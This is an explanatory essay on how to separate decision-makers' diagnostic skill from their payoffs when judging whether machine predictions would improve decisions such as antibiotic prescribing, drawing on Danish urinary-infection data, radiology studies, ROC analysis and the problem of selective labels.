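# Separating skill from payoffs when judging whether machine predictions would improve human decisions

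## The decision, the prediction and the question to be answered

Doctors decide whether to prescribe a drug, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and radiologists decide whether to report pneumonia. They have to choose before learning the fact that would settle the matter, and people in the same job often decide similar cases differently. Over the past decade or so, economists and computer scientists have asked whether a machine prediction of that fact, computed from records of earlier cases, would lead to better decisions. The answer depends on why the decisions differ. Some people may assess cases more accurately than others, or people who assess them equally well may differ in how much they want to avoid each kind of mistake. A prediction can help people assess cases more accurately, but it doesn't directly change which mistakes they most want to avoid.

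A patient comes to a general practitioner with pain and a constant urge to urinate. The cause may be a bacterial infection of the urinary tract, which calls for an antibiotic, or something like bladder stones, which an antibiotic won't help. A hospital laboratory can determine from a urine sample whether the patient has a bacterial infection, but in the Danish practices studied in *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2023), the result took 3.1 days on average to arrive. An untreated infection is painful and occasionally becomes dangerous, so the doctor has to decide at once whether to prescribe. Prescribing also does harm, largely to other people, because antibiotic use breeds resistant bacteria.

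The study covers 36,972 first consultations in 175 clinics, all with a laboratory test. Doctors prescribed an antibiotic before the result in 39 percent of cases, and 38 percent of patients turned out to have an infection. Although these rates are close, doctors made many errors. On average, the clinics gave an antibiotic to 60 percent of infected patients and 26 percent of uninfected ones. Out of 1,000 such patients, about 380 have an infection, of whom 228 get an antibiotic and 152 do not. This gives a miss rate (missed infections as a share of all cases) of 15 percent. Of the 620 without an infection, about 161 get a drug they do not need.

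### Judging and choosing

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a study of radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays, split such decisions into two steps. The doctor first judges how likely it is that the patient is infected, and then chooses whether that likelihood is high enough to act on. Whether the patient is infected is the state, the fact that the decision should match. The doctor's skill is how much her information reveals about the state. Her payoffs are how bad she considers each kind of error, treating a patient who has no infection or leaving an infected one untreated. Both can depend partly on her surroundings. According to *The role of diagnostic skill*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study, skill may include effort and the quality of colleagues' information, and payoffs may reflect outside incentives.

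A prediction helps only with the first step. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. An algorithm can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank still has to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer or by paying a thief. They call working out these losses "judgment" and assume that only humans can do it. That assumption is more doubtful now than in 2017, but the separation of the two steps does not depend on it.

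The separation was made in diagnostic imaging before it was used in economics. Imaging research has long distinguished a reader's ability to tell cases apart from a tendency to over-read or under-read them, a distinction that *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* traces to Metz. In economics, two lines of research led to it. Research on variation in medical practice had documented large differences in how doctors treat similar patients, and much of it attributed them to preferences. Research on "prediction policy problems", a label associated with Kleinberg and colleagues, studied decisions such as bail, where a forecast is central, and compared human choices with rules based on an algorithm's ranking. Both lines tended to hold either skill or preferences fixed. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in the first version of *Machine Predictions and Human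 Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, point out that Kleinberg and colleagues' bail study assumed that judges were equally good at predicting, while Currie and MacLeod's study of caesarean sections assumed that doctors shared the same preferences. The two lines met around 2018 to 2020, when Chan and colleagues let both skill and preferences vary and Ribers and Ullrich added machine predictions to a model of the same kind.

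### Skill and the ROC curve

A definition of skill should not depend on anyone's payoffs, or the two steps are no longer separate. Chan and colleagues take theirs from the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, ranked one source of information above another if a person using it could do at least as well as with the other, whatever the losses. This is equivalent to saying that the poorer source is the better one with noise added, which Blackwell proved in that paper for problems with two possible states, such as infected and uninfected. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, added that with two states the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error.

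Two rates describe those errors. The true positive rate is the share of infected patients whom the doctor treats (60 percent in the Danish clinics), and the false positive rate is the share of uninfected patients whom she treats (26 percent). Both rates are zero if she treats nobody and 100 percent if she treats everybody. As she becomes more willing to treat, the two rates rise together and trace her receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing gives the diagonal. Better information bows the curve towards the top left corner, where she would treat every infected patient and no one else. One doctor is at least as skilled as another, in Blackwell's sense, if and only if her curve never falls below the other's.

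The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all this in one number. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains it as the probability that a randomly drawn patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly drawn one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Curves can cross, however, and then neither source of information is better for everyone. The urine dipstick, a strip that gives an immediate but rough result, combines two tests for which this is true. *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a true positive rate of 47 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent for the nitrite test, against 81 and 42 percent for the leukocyte test. The areas under the two curves are almost equal, at 0.685 and 0.695. If 38 percent of patients have an infection, a positive nitrite result raises the probability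 of infection to 74 percent and a negative one lowers it to 27 percent. For the leukocyte test, the figures are 54 and 17 percent. A doctor who treats whenever the probability exceeds 20 percent would treat every patient whatever the nitrite result, so that test does not help her, while the leukocyte test would spare some patients a prescription. A doctor who treats only above 60 percent would never treat on the basis of the leukocyte test, but would treat patients with a positive nitrite result. Similarly, the value of a machine prediction to a particular doctor depends on the probability above which she treats, even if its AUC is impressive.

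### The action threshold

The 20 and 60 percent in that example are action thresholds, the probability of the state above which a decision-maker acts. Payoffs fix the threshold, and the derivation takes two lines. Let p be the probability of infection. Pauker and Kassirer's model, which *The threshold model revisited* restates, assigns a utility to each of the four combinations of action and state:

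- expected utility of treating = p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2
- expected utility of not treating = p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4

U1 and U3 are the values for a patient who has the disease, with and without treatment; U2 and U4 are the corresponding values for a patient who does not have it. Treating is better when p·(U1 − U3) is larger than (1 − p)·(U4 − U2). Let B = U1 − U3 be the net benefit of treating a sick patient, and H = U4 − U2 the net harm of treating a healthy one. The doctor should then treat when p exceeds H/(B + H), or equivalently 1/(1 + B/H). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

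Two notations for payoffs are easy to confuse. Chan and colleagues set the loss from a false alarm at 1, from a miss at b, and from a correct decision at zero. So B is b, H is 1, and the radiologist acts when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + b). Their average estimate of b is 6.71, which puts the threshold at 0.13. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of radiologists, b rises from 5.60 to 7.91, so the threshold falls from about 0.15 to 0.11.

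Ribers and Ullrich instead set the harm of leaving an infection untreated until the test result arrives at 1, and the harm of every prescription at c, whether or not the patient turns out to need it. (They write β for c, but Chan and colleagues use β for what is b here.) Waiting does an average harm of p, so the doctor prescribes when p exceeds c. The mean estimate of c across clinics is 0.43.

Prescribing subtracts c from the payoff even when the patient is infected. Treating an infected patient therefore gains 1 − c, and treating an uninfected one loses c, so b = (1 − c)/c and c = 1/(1 + b). A c of 0.43 corresponds to a b of about 1.3. Taking b as 1/c would wrongly give a b of 2.3 and a threshold of 0.30 instead of 0.43.

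On the common scale, the average radiologist acts at 13 percent and the average general practitioner at 43 percent. A patient with a suspected urinary infection who leaves without a prescription waits about three days for a definite answer, whereas one with overlooked pneumonia goes home with no result pending. The general practitioners' figure also includes any weight they give to antibiotic resistance. For both reasons, their higher figure does not necessarily mean that they care less about their patients.

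### From the threshold to a point on the curve

Skill fixes the curve, and payoffs fix the point on it. If a share s of patients has the infection, the expected cost of errors per patient, counted in false alarms, is

s·b·(1 − true positive rate) + (1 − s)·(false positive rate).

The doctor does best at the point where the slope of her curve equals (1 − s)/(s·b). With s at 0.38 and b at 1.3, the slope is about 1.2, so she accepts one more percentage point of false positives only if it brings at least 1.2 more percentage points of true positives. A larger b lowers the required slope and moves her up the curve, so she treats more patients of both kinds.

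How often a doctor acts depends on the curve as well as on the payoffs. Chan and colleagues show that when misses are much worse than false alarms, a radiologist with noisier information may be right to diagnose more patients than a better-informed colleague with identical payoffs, because she is less able to tell which cases are dangerous. A guideline that forced both to diagnose at the same rate could then do harm.

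### What counts as an improvement

Nearly every change in decisions reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so judging whether it is an improvement requires a social weight on the two. Imagine a tool that leads doctors to treat 20 more infected patients per 1,000 and 30 more uninfected ones. At c = 0.43, the 50 extra prescriptions count as a loss of 21.5 against a gain of 20, so the tool does slightly more harm than good. A health authority that sets c at 0.30 would count a loss of only 15 and favor the tool. The gain and loss are equal at c = 0.40. Plain accuracy also implies a weight, because counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad amounts to a threshold of 0.50. The weight is irrelevant only when neither kind of error increases and at least one falls.

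The weight also has to match the policy's aim. If the Danish doctors had an instant and flawless test, they would treat 380 patients in 1,000, where they now treat 389. The 152 infected patients who currently go without an antibiotic would get one, and the 161 needless prescriptions would disappear. Patients would benefit greatly, but total antibiotic use would barely fall, so a ministry that had bought the test to cut prescribing would be disappointed. Ribers and Ullrich similarly conclude that, with imperfect machine predictions, reducing prescribing requires a change in doctors' incentives as well as better information.

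### Three uses of a prediction

The mildest use of a prediction is to show it to the doctor and let her decide. Her own payoffs still apply, and the prediction changes her decision only if it moves her belief across her threshold. The analyst therefore needs to ask how much the prediction adds to what she has already worked out. If she has taken full account of the patient's age and history, a prediction based on the same facts may add nothing. She also may not fully believe the prediction. In a survey experiment with 372 Danish primary care physicians, Huang and colleagues found that doctors shifted their beliefs 41 percent less after an AI prediction than after a dipstick result of the same stated accuracy.

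A health authority can go further and impose a rule based on the prediction. *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2019) examines policies that delay antibiotics for some patients until the test result is in. Such a rule sets its own threshold, so it changes both the information and the payoffs behind the decision, and a fall in prescribing may have little to do with the quality of the prediction. The analyst has to separate the gain from ranking patients better from the gain from overruling the doctors' trade-off. It also matters whether doctors would comply, and whether the rule ignores a drawback that they were right to consider.

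Replacing the decision-maker with the algorithm in every case discards her private information, meaning whatever she sees that is not in the algorithm's data, such as the way a patient describes the pain. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that full automation may not be the best policy in radiology when humans have such information. The analyst needs to determine whether the algorithm, at the socially chosen threshold, makes less harmful errors than the doctor does with her own information and her own threshold. This requires knowing each patient's true state, whichever way the doctor decided. Laboratory tests provide this for the urine samples, but a court never observes what a jailed defendant would have done on release, a gap in the data that researchers call selective labels.

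## Why records of decisions cannot by themselves show whether a prediction would help

A prescribing register lists who got an antibiotic and which doctor prescribed it. Suppose a health authority has such a register for three doctors with similar patients, and wants to know how a machine prediction would change their prescribing. It can work out how often each doctor prescribes. But the effect of the prediction depends on both the doctor's skill and her action threshold, and her prescribing rate reflects both without separating them.

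### Beliefs and payoffs in choice data

Economists call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data on choices would fit several explanations. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) describes the problem for choice under uncertainty in general. Economists usually assume that people assign probabilities to uncertain events and utilities to outcomes, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Many pairs of probabilities and utilities lead to the same choice.

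Manski's example is the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining two utility functions (one selfish, one that weights both players' payoffs equally) with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half. One of these four is a selfish proposer who believes that the chance of acceptance rises in proportion to the offer, and so expects to earn the most by offering half.

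A wrong assumption about what people know can also distort what an analyst infers about their preferences. In Manski's work on schooling, a researcher assumes that young people consider their own ability when they estimate the financial return to education. If they don't, the researcher may wrongly conclude from their choices that they are indifferent to that return. Similarly, an analyst who misjudges what a doctor can tell from an examination may misread the doctor's payoffs.

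Decision theorists faced an older form of this problem when they tried to infer beliefs from bets. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed and who privately puts his chance of recovery at 10 percent. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it were worth twice as much, she would bet on his recovery like someone who put the chance at 18 percent and valued money equally either way. Her bets reveal her probability only if the value of money does not depend on what happens. Leonard Savage, whose theory relies on that assumption, admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Tsakas considers the assumption doubtful in medical decisions, among other cases. A prescription is a kind of bet that the patient has an infection,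 and its stakes depend on whether the patient has one.

A machine prediction changes a doctor's beliefs but not her payoffs, so two pairs of beliefs and payoffs that fit her past decisions equally well can imply different decisions once she sees the prediction. Some theorists have argued that the split between beliefs and payoffs does not matter, since any pair that fits a person's choices will also predict her next choice of the same kind. That is a fair argument if the aim is to forecast next year's prescriptions under unchanged conditions.

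Research on discrimination faces the same difficulty, because an employer may turn down a group of applicants out of dislike or because of a mistaken belief about their productivity. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, found that fewer than 7 percent of the empirical economics papers they reviewed considered inaccurate beliefs. They also draw curves, each joining the combinations of preferences and beliefs that lead to the same amount of discrimination. One could draw similar curves for prescribing rates.

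### Three doctors and their thresholds

Three imaginary doctors each see 1,000 patients, of whom 400 have an infection:

- Doctor A treats 60 percent of the infected patients and 25 percent of the others, which makes 240 + 150 = 390 prescriptions.
- Doctor B treats 75 percent and 15 percent, which makes 300 + 90 = 390.
- Doctor C treats about 79 percent and 45 percent, which makes 316 + 270 = 586.

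The register contains only the totals, so an analyst needs a model of what the doctors see to recover skill and payoffs from the percentages. The usual model in psychology represents everything a doctor learns about a patient as a single number, the signal. The signal is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 0 among uninfected patients and a higher mean, d′, among infected patients. The doctor treats a patient whenever the signal exceeds her cutoff. The larger d′ is, the better she can tell infected patients from uninfected ones, so d′ measures her skill.

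Let z(x) be the value below which a share x of a standard normal distribution falls, and Φ the reverse operation, which turns a value into a share. Then

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate).

For A, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.674) = 0.93, and for B it is 0.674 − (−1.036) = 1.71. For C it is also 0.93. The difference between the signals of a random infected and a random uninfected patient has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the area under the curve is Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.74 for A and C and 0.89 for B.

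The action threshold comes from the cutoff. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain that the slope of the ROC curve at the doctor's operating point equals a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common a signal exactly at the cutoff is among infected patients than among uninfected ones. With normal signals of equal spread,

likelihood ratio = exp{[z(false positive rate)² − z(true positive rate)²] / 2}.

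For A the exponent is (0.455 − 0.064)/2 = 0.195, and the ratio is 1.22. Before the examination, the odds of infection are 400 to 600, or 0.667. Multiplying by 1.22 gives odds of 0.81, so a patient right at A's cutoff has a 45 percent chance of infection, which is A's action threshold. B's ratio is 1.36 and her threshold is 48 percent. C's ratio is 0.73 and her threshold is 33 percent. These thresholds imply that A and B consider a missed infection slightly worse than a needless prescription (1.2 and 1.1 times as bad), and C considers it about twice as bad.

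So A and B prescribe equally often but differ greatly in skill, while A and C are equally skilled and differ in payoffs.

The totals alone can't determine both a doctor's skill and threshold, because they give only one number per doctor. A doctor with a d′ of just 0.50 and a threshold of 0.43 would also write 390 prescriptions, 202 of them for infected patients. C's 586 prescriptions could equally come from someone with B's skill and a threshold of 0.22. These examples also assume that 400 patients have an infection, which the register doesn't record either.

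Even with both percentages, we have to assume a curve to work out someone's accuracy and threshold. Swets and colleagues describe two ways of reading mammograms, one with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20, the other with 95 and 50, and point out that these numbers alone don't show whether the accuracy differs. Under the equal-spread model, the accuracy is nearly the same, with a d′ of 1.68 for the first and 1.64 for the second. But *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (2026) reports that in detection experiments, signals often vary more when the target is present than when it is absent. If the signals of infected patients had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1, A's 60 and 25 percent would imply a threshold of 0.39, not 0.45.

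### The same prediction for all three

Now suppose each doctor gets a machine prediction with an area under the curve of 0.725, the value Ribers and Ullrich report for their algorithm on the Danish consultations. Assume that, among patients with the same infection status, the prediction's errors are unrelated to the doctor's, and that she combines the prediction with her own information perfectly.

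An area of 0.725 corresponds to a d′ of √2 × z(0.725) = 0.85. When two signals are independent, their combined d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. *A signal-detection account of item-based and ensemble-based visual change detection* (Azarov, Grigorev and Utochkin, 2024) sets out this rule for visual memory. Doctor A's combined d′ is therefore √(0.93² + 0.85²) = 1.26.

Her payoffs have not changed, so she still treats above a probability of 0.45, which again means a likelihood ratio above 1.22. On the new, more informative signal, this ratio lies at a cutoff of

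ln(1.22)/d′ + d′/2 = 0.156 + 0.628 = 0.783.

She now treats Φ(1.255 − 0.783) = 68.2 percent of infected patients and Φ(−0.783) = 21.7 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, she treats about 273 who are infected and 130 who are not. The same steps for B and C complete the table, which keeps one decimal so that readers can check the sums.

| Per 1,000 patients | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
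|---|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| d′ alone | 0.93 | 1.71 | 0.93 |
| Infected patients treated | 240.0 | 300.0 | 315.5 |
| Uninfected patients treated | 150.0 | 90.0 | 270.0 |
| Total treated | 390.0 | 390.0 | 585.5 |
| d′ with the prediction | 1.26 | 1.91 | 1.26 |
| Infected patients treated | 272.6 | 314.3 | 324.0 |
| Uninfected patients treated | 130.0 | 79.3 | 211.7 |
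| Total treated | 402.6 | 393.6 | 535.7 |

All three doctors make fewer errors of both kinds, but the effect on prescribing differs. A writes 13 more prescriptions and C writes 50 fewer, although they have the same skill and get the same prediction.

This happens because A and C make different choices when in doubt. If A knew only that the average patient has a 40 percent chance of infection, she would not treat, because 40 percent is below her threshold. Better information therefore mostly helps her find infected patients she would have left untreated. She treats 33 more infected patients and 20 fewer uninfected ones. C would treat the average patient, so better information mostly helps her rule out infection. She treats 58 fewer uninfected patients and only 8 more infected ones.

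With the prediction, B treats 14 more infections and writes 11 fewer needless prescriptions. She gains less than A mainly because she already knows more, so the prediction raises her d′ by only 0.20, compared with 0.33 for A. Her slightly higher threshold makes little difference. With A's threshold, she would treat 13 more infections and write 12 fewer needless prescriptions.

The other doctors who fit the register would respond differently again. The one with a d′ of 0.50 starts from the same 390 prescriptions as A and B but would go up to 420. The one with B's skill and a threshold of 0.22 starts from C's 586 and would come down to 555, not 536. An authority that has only the totals cannot choose between these forecasts.

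Assuming that the errors are unrelated makes the prediction look more helpful than it may be. Azarov and colleagues simulated observers who combine their memories of single objects with an impression of the whole group. When both came from the same glance, with no further noise, the group impression added nothing. Similarly, A would stay at 390 if the algorithm only repeated what she already knew.

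### When the doctor's beliefs are wrong

So far the doctors have known that 40 percent of their patients have an infection. Suppose instead that A believes the figure is 50 percent. The likelihood ratio at her cutoff is still 1.22, but she starts from even odds, so she thinks a patient there has a 55 percent chance of infection. A doctor with this mistaken belief and a threshold of 0.55 treats exactly the same patients as one with correct beliefs and a threshold of 0.45. Even with laboratory results for every patient, we could not distinguish the two doctors, because their decisions and outcomes are identical.

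The two doctors could respond very differently to the prediction. If the mistaken doctor adds the new evidence to her old starting point, she writes 403 prescriptions, as A does. But the prediction may come as a well-calibrated probability that also corrects her idea of how common infections are. She then still prescribes only at 55 percent or above, but the probability is now accurate, and she treats only about 304 patients. Of these, 224 are infected, compared with the 240 infected patients she treated before, because the correction removed an error that had been offsetting her reluctance to prescribe.

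Economists commonly exclude such cases by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's probabilities are objectively correct given what they know. Manski objects that people trying to learn these probabilities face the same obstacles as economists, who seldom succeed. In *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* (2017), he responds to a famous defense of the assumption by Milton Friedman and Savage, who compared people to an expert pool player who predicts the path of the balls without knowing the physics. Manski answers that the pool player has a stable environment and plenty of practice, and that most people making economic decisions have neither.

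Some decision-makers are closer to the pool player than others. A general practitioner who sends off a urine sample learns within days whether she was right, but a judge gets no such feedback on jailed defendants. The assumption of correct beliefs is thus easier to defend for the Danish doctors than for bail. It is also less useful here than in many economic applications, because beliefs are correct relative to the information a doctor has, and the analyst is partly trying to find out how much information that is. Doctors A, B and C all had correct beliefs, but an analyst still could not infer their skill from their prescribing rates.

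### Assuming equal skill or equal payoffs

The earlier studies filled the gap by assuming that either skill or preferences were fixed. Chan and colleagues cite another example, a study by Abaluck and colleagues that let doctors differ only in their thresholds. The example of the three doctors shows how either assumption can affect a forecast.

The first analyst has the register, knows that 40 percent of patients have an infection, and believes that every doctor has A's skill. This analyst is right about A and C. But because B prescribes as often as A, the analyst takes B to have the same skill and the same threshold, 0.45. The analyst therefore forecasts that the tool would lead B to treat 33 more infections and write 20 fewer needless prescriptions, about twice the true benefit. If the authority paid for the tool doctor by doctor, it would overpay for B.

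By assuming equal skill, the analyst would also overlook the possibility of teaching A what B does differently, which could help more than the algorithm would. B writes the same number of prescriptions as A but treats 60 more infected patients and 60 fewer uninfected ones. She may, for example, take a better history or read the dipstick more carefully.

An analyst might instead assume that everyone shares A's threshold of 0.45 and differs only in skill. A and B would again look identical, because under this model only one value of d′ produces 390 prescriptions at that threshold. The forecast for B would be wrong by the same amount as before, even though their thresholds are nearly the same. This happens because skill has so little effect on prescribing rates here. Going from A's skill to B's at a threshold of 0.45 would add only 18 prescriptions per 1,000, which a small difference in thresholds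 can cancel.

No lack of skill can explain C's 586 prescriptions if the threshold is 0.45. A doctor with that threshold treats nobody if she knows nothing, 400 patients if she knows everything, and never more than about 408 at levels of skill in between. No other common threshold yields both 390 and 586 either, because in this model any threshold below 0.40 leads to more than 400 prescriptions at every level of skill, and any threshold above 0.40 leads to fewer than 500. A careful analyst would notice the contradiction and drop the assumption of a common threshold, but one could also keep it by supposing that C's patients are sicker, which the register does not rule out.

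C diagnoses urinary infections as well as A does, and prescribes more because her payoffs differ. An analyst who blamed her high rate on poor diagnosis would expect the prediction to bring her down to 408 prescriptions or fewer, a drop of more than 170, but the actual drop is 50. The authority might also send her on a course in diagnosing these infections, but it would have to change her payoffs to make her prescribe like A.

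Laboratory results for all 3,000 patients would expose both mistakes if the doctors' beliefs are accurate. B treats more of the infected patients than A and fewer of the uninfected ones, so the two cannot have the same ROC curve. The results would also show that A and C are at different points on one curve.

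## Obtaining outcomes for every case

Few decisions come with a laboratory result for every case. Court records show whether released defendants attended their hearings, but they have no such outcome for jailed defendants. This is called the problem of selective labels ("label" is the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome). Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart disease prediction, cites 1983 work showing that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test.

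In the X-ray study, a patient usually gets antibiotics if the radiologist reports pneumonia, and after treatment it is often impossible to tell whether she had the disease. Chan and colleagues found that 92.6 percent of patients with a diagnosis had a prescription for a suitable antibiotic within five days. The disease can be detected later in patients who went home without a diagnosis, because untreated pneumonia tends to get worse.

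*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that come to exist only if the decision-maker accepts the case. Whether a patient had pneumonia on the day of an X-ray is a label of the first kind, and a better test that day could have revealed it. No test could show what a jailed defendant would have done on release, so any figure for jailed defendants has to come from the behavior of other people.

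### Relying on the recorded outcomes alone

The Danish urine samples show how large the resulting error can be, because every patient in the sample has a test result. If the laboratory had reported results only for patients whom the doctor did not treat at once, an analyst would have found an infection rate of 25 percent and might have assumed that it applied to all patients. *Machine learning and physician prescribing*, a companion study of 48,406 consultations by Ribers and Ullrich, reports a rate of 60 percent among the treated patients.

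A common remedy is to give more weight to recorded cases that resemble the missing ones in characteristics such as age and history. This works if outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among cases with the same recorded characteristics, those with a known outcome are no different from those without. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that this assumption is enough to determine exactly which combinations of accuracy and fairness an algorithm can achieve. But it is awkward in a study of skill, because it implies that the decision-maker had no useful private information. The Danish results contradict it, since among patients with the same predicted risk, those whom doctors treated had infections more often than those they didn't treat.

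Liu and colleagues also examine what an analyst can learn without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. Usually the analyst can only find a range for an algorithm's performance, but can sometimes tell that one algorithm is better than another without knowing how accurate either is. In some cases, they can construct an algorithm that makes fewer errors than the current one in each of two groups, without widening the gap between the groups' rates of favorable decisions, whatever the missing outcomes are. An intermediate approach, which they credit to Rambachan and co-authors (2025), is to assume a limit on how selective the missing outcomes are and work out the resulting range for a prediction's performance. For example, an analyst might assume that jailed defendants would miss court at most twice as often as similar released ones.

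Selective labels also affect the algorithm itself if it learns from the recorded cases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model accepts only people with a certain trait, and everyone it accepts turns out well. Each retraining then favors putting as much weight on the trait as the model allows. The new data can't correct this because they include no outcomes for the people the model rejected.

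### Outcomes that arrive whatever the doctor decides

The cleanest solution is to study decisions where the state becomes known whatever the decision-maker chooses. The Danish laboratory results arrive about three days after the consultation, whether or not the doctor has prescribed an antibiotic. Ribers and Ullrich could therefore count all four combinations of decision and state in their 36,972 consultations, which gave true and false positive rates of 60 and 26 percent.

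Ribers and Ullrich started with 156,694 urine samples that general practitioners sent in from 2010 to 2012. They dropped 39,592 from pregnant women, many of whom have routine screening tests without symptoms. They dropped another 51,183 because the patient had taken an antibiotic or had a test in the previous 28 days, and the doctor might therefore have known more than usual. This left 65,919 samples. They trained the algorithm on those from 2010 and studied decisions in 2011 and 2012, in clinics with at least 100 consultations. The exact dates of samples, results and pharmacy purchases show which prescriptions came before the result. Patients who never collected the drug count as untreated, but this error is probably small because Danish patients usually collect their prescriptions.

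This design needs neither random assignment nor a model to find the error rates. Its weakness is that doctors choose which patients get a laboratory test. Over two years, the average clinic did a dipstick test on 486 patients and sent samples to the laboratory for 169, or 35 percent as many. Doctors are supposed to use the laboratory when the quick tests are inconclusive, so the patients with laboratory results may be unusually hard to diagnose.

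Suppose a doctor sees 300 patients with urinary symptoms. The diagnosis is obvious for 200 of them (100 have an infection and 100 do not), and she gets them all right without a laboratory test. She is unsure about the other 100, so she tests them. Of these, 40 have an infection and she treats 24 of them; 60 do not and she treats 15. In the laboratory data, her true positive rate is 60 percent and her false positive rate is 25 percent, the same as Doctor A's, for a d′ of 0.93. But over all 300 patients, she treated 89 percent of the infected and 9 percent of the uninfected, for a d′ of about 2.5. An equally skilled colleague who tested every patient would therefore appear far more skilled in the laboratory data.

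Ribers and Ullrich acknowledge that differences in how hard patients are to diagnose limit comparisons of skill between clinics. But they say this doesn't affect their policy forecasts, because each forecast holds fixed the clinic's tested patients and what the doctor learns from examining them. The data are therefore better suited to predicting what a tool would do for these patients than to ranking the doctors.

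Ribers and Ullrich also checked whether doctors pick patients for testing using information that the registers don't contain. Earlier research in Danish practices had found that neither a suspected complication nor the quick-test results predicted whether a doctor would use the laboratory. Ribers and Ullrich compared clinics whose samples often contained bacteria with clinics whose samples seldom did. The nitrite dipstick detects *E. coli* but misses several other species, so if doctors were choosing patients by their dipstick results, the mix of species should differ between the two groups. The differences were small, and adjusting for predicted risk made them smaller and no longer statistically significant. The same was true of resistance to the five usual antibiotics. The two groups also used the quick tests about equally often.

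In the companion study, Ribers and Ullrich calculated the predicted risk of patients who got an antibiotic for a urinary infection without a laboratory test. These risks closely resembled those of infected patients in the tested sample. A simulated prescribing rule also had similar effects in clinics that tested often and those that tested rarely.

These checks make it less likely that testing habits explain the differences between clinics. They would not detect a habit that all clinics share, such as testing only doubtful cases, and they cannot show whether an untested patient had an infection. Ribers and Ullrich are therefore careful about extending their results to other consultations. They say it is possible, in the extreme case, that predictions could not reduce prescribing there at all without leaving more infections untreated.

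Even a perfect laboratory test measures bacteria in the urine, not the need for treatment, and some people carry bacteria without being ill. The companion study looked at 1,820 patients who tested positive and whom the simulated rule would have treated at once, but whose doctors had waited. After the result arrived, 71.8 percent of them got an antibiotic. About 24 percent of such infections clear up on their own, so the doctors seem to have agreed with the test result for most of the patients who were still ill.

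### Bounds on the number of cases

When the state is missing for every treated patient, the analyst can still calculate a doctor's error rates if the share of her patients who have the condition is known. Subtracting the share she missed gives the share she treated correctly, and the rest of her treatments were unnecessary. Quasi-random assignment of patients helps the analyst find the share with the condition because it makes that share the same for every doctor.

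Suppose the laboratory had tested only the untreated patients of Doctors A, B and C. Out of 1,000 patients, Doctor A treated 390 and left 160 infected patients untreated. Somewhere between none and all of the 390 had an infection, so the total lies between 160 and 550. In general,

miss rate ≤ prevalence ≤ miss rate + action rate.

Doctor B also treated 390 patients but missed only 100, so the number with the condition is between 100 and 490. Doctor C treated 586 and missed 84, which gives a range of 84 to 670. If patients were assigned to the three doctors at random, the true number must fit all three ranges, so it lies between 160 and 490. In this example it is 400. Each range is as wide as the number of patients the doctor treated, so the doctors who treat the fewest usually narrow the estimate the most. If a doctor treated no one, her miss rate would equal the prevalence.

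Radiologists diagnose pneumonia in far fewer patients than general practitioners treat for urinary infections, so the bounds on pneumonia's prevalence are tighter. Chan and colleagues sorted the radiologists into ten groups by diagnosis rate, so that the result would depend less on one person's unusual figures, and kept the range that fitted all ten groups, 1.5 to 7.4 percent. The estimate is 5.1 percent under a model that also assumes normally distributed signals. These percentages exclude about a third of the X-rays, such as those ordered for a broken rib, which Chan and colleagues treated as ones on which no radiologist would report pneumonia.

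This range looks narrow, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one radiologist. Take someone who reports pneumonia in 100 of 1,000 patients and misses it in 10:

| Assumed prevalence | Correct diagnoses | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 5 | 33 percent | 9.6 percent |
| 5.1 percent | 41 | 80 percent | 6.2 percent |
| 7.4 percent | 64 | 86 percent | 3.9 percent |

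Comparisons between radiologists are much safer. When two radiologists face the same prevalence, the one who misses fewer patients always has the higher true positive rate, and the one with fewer diagnoses and misses combined always has the lower false positive rate. A radiologist who does better on both rates therefore does so at any prevalence, so the finding that radiologists differ in skill does not depend on the prevalence being 5.1 percent.

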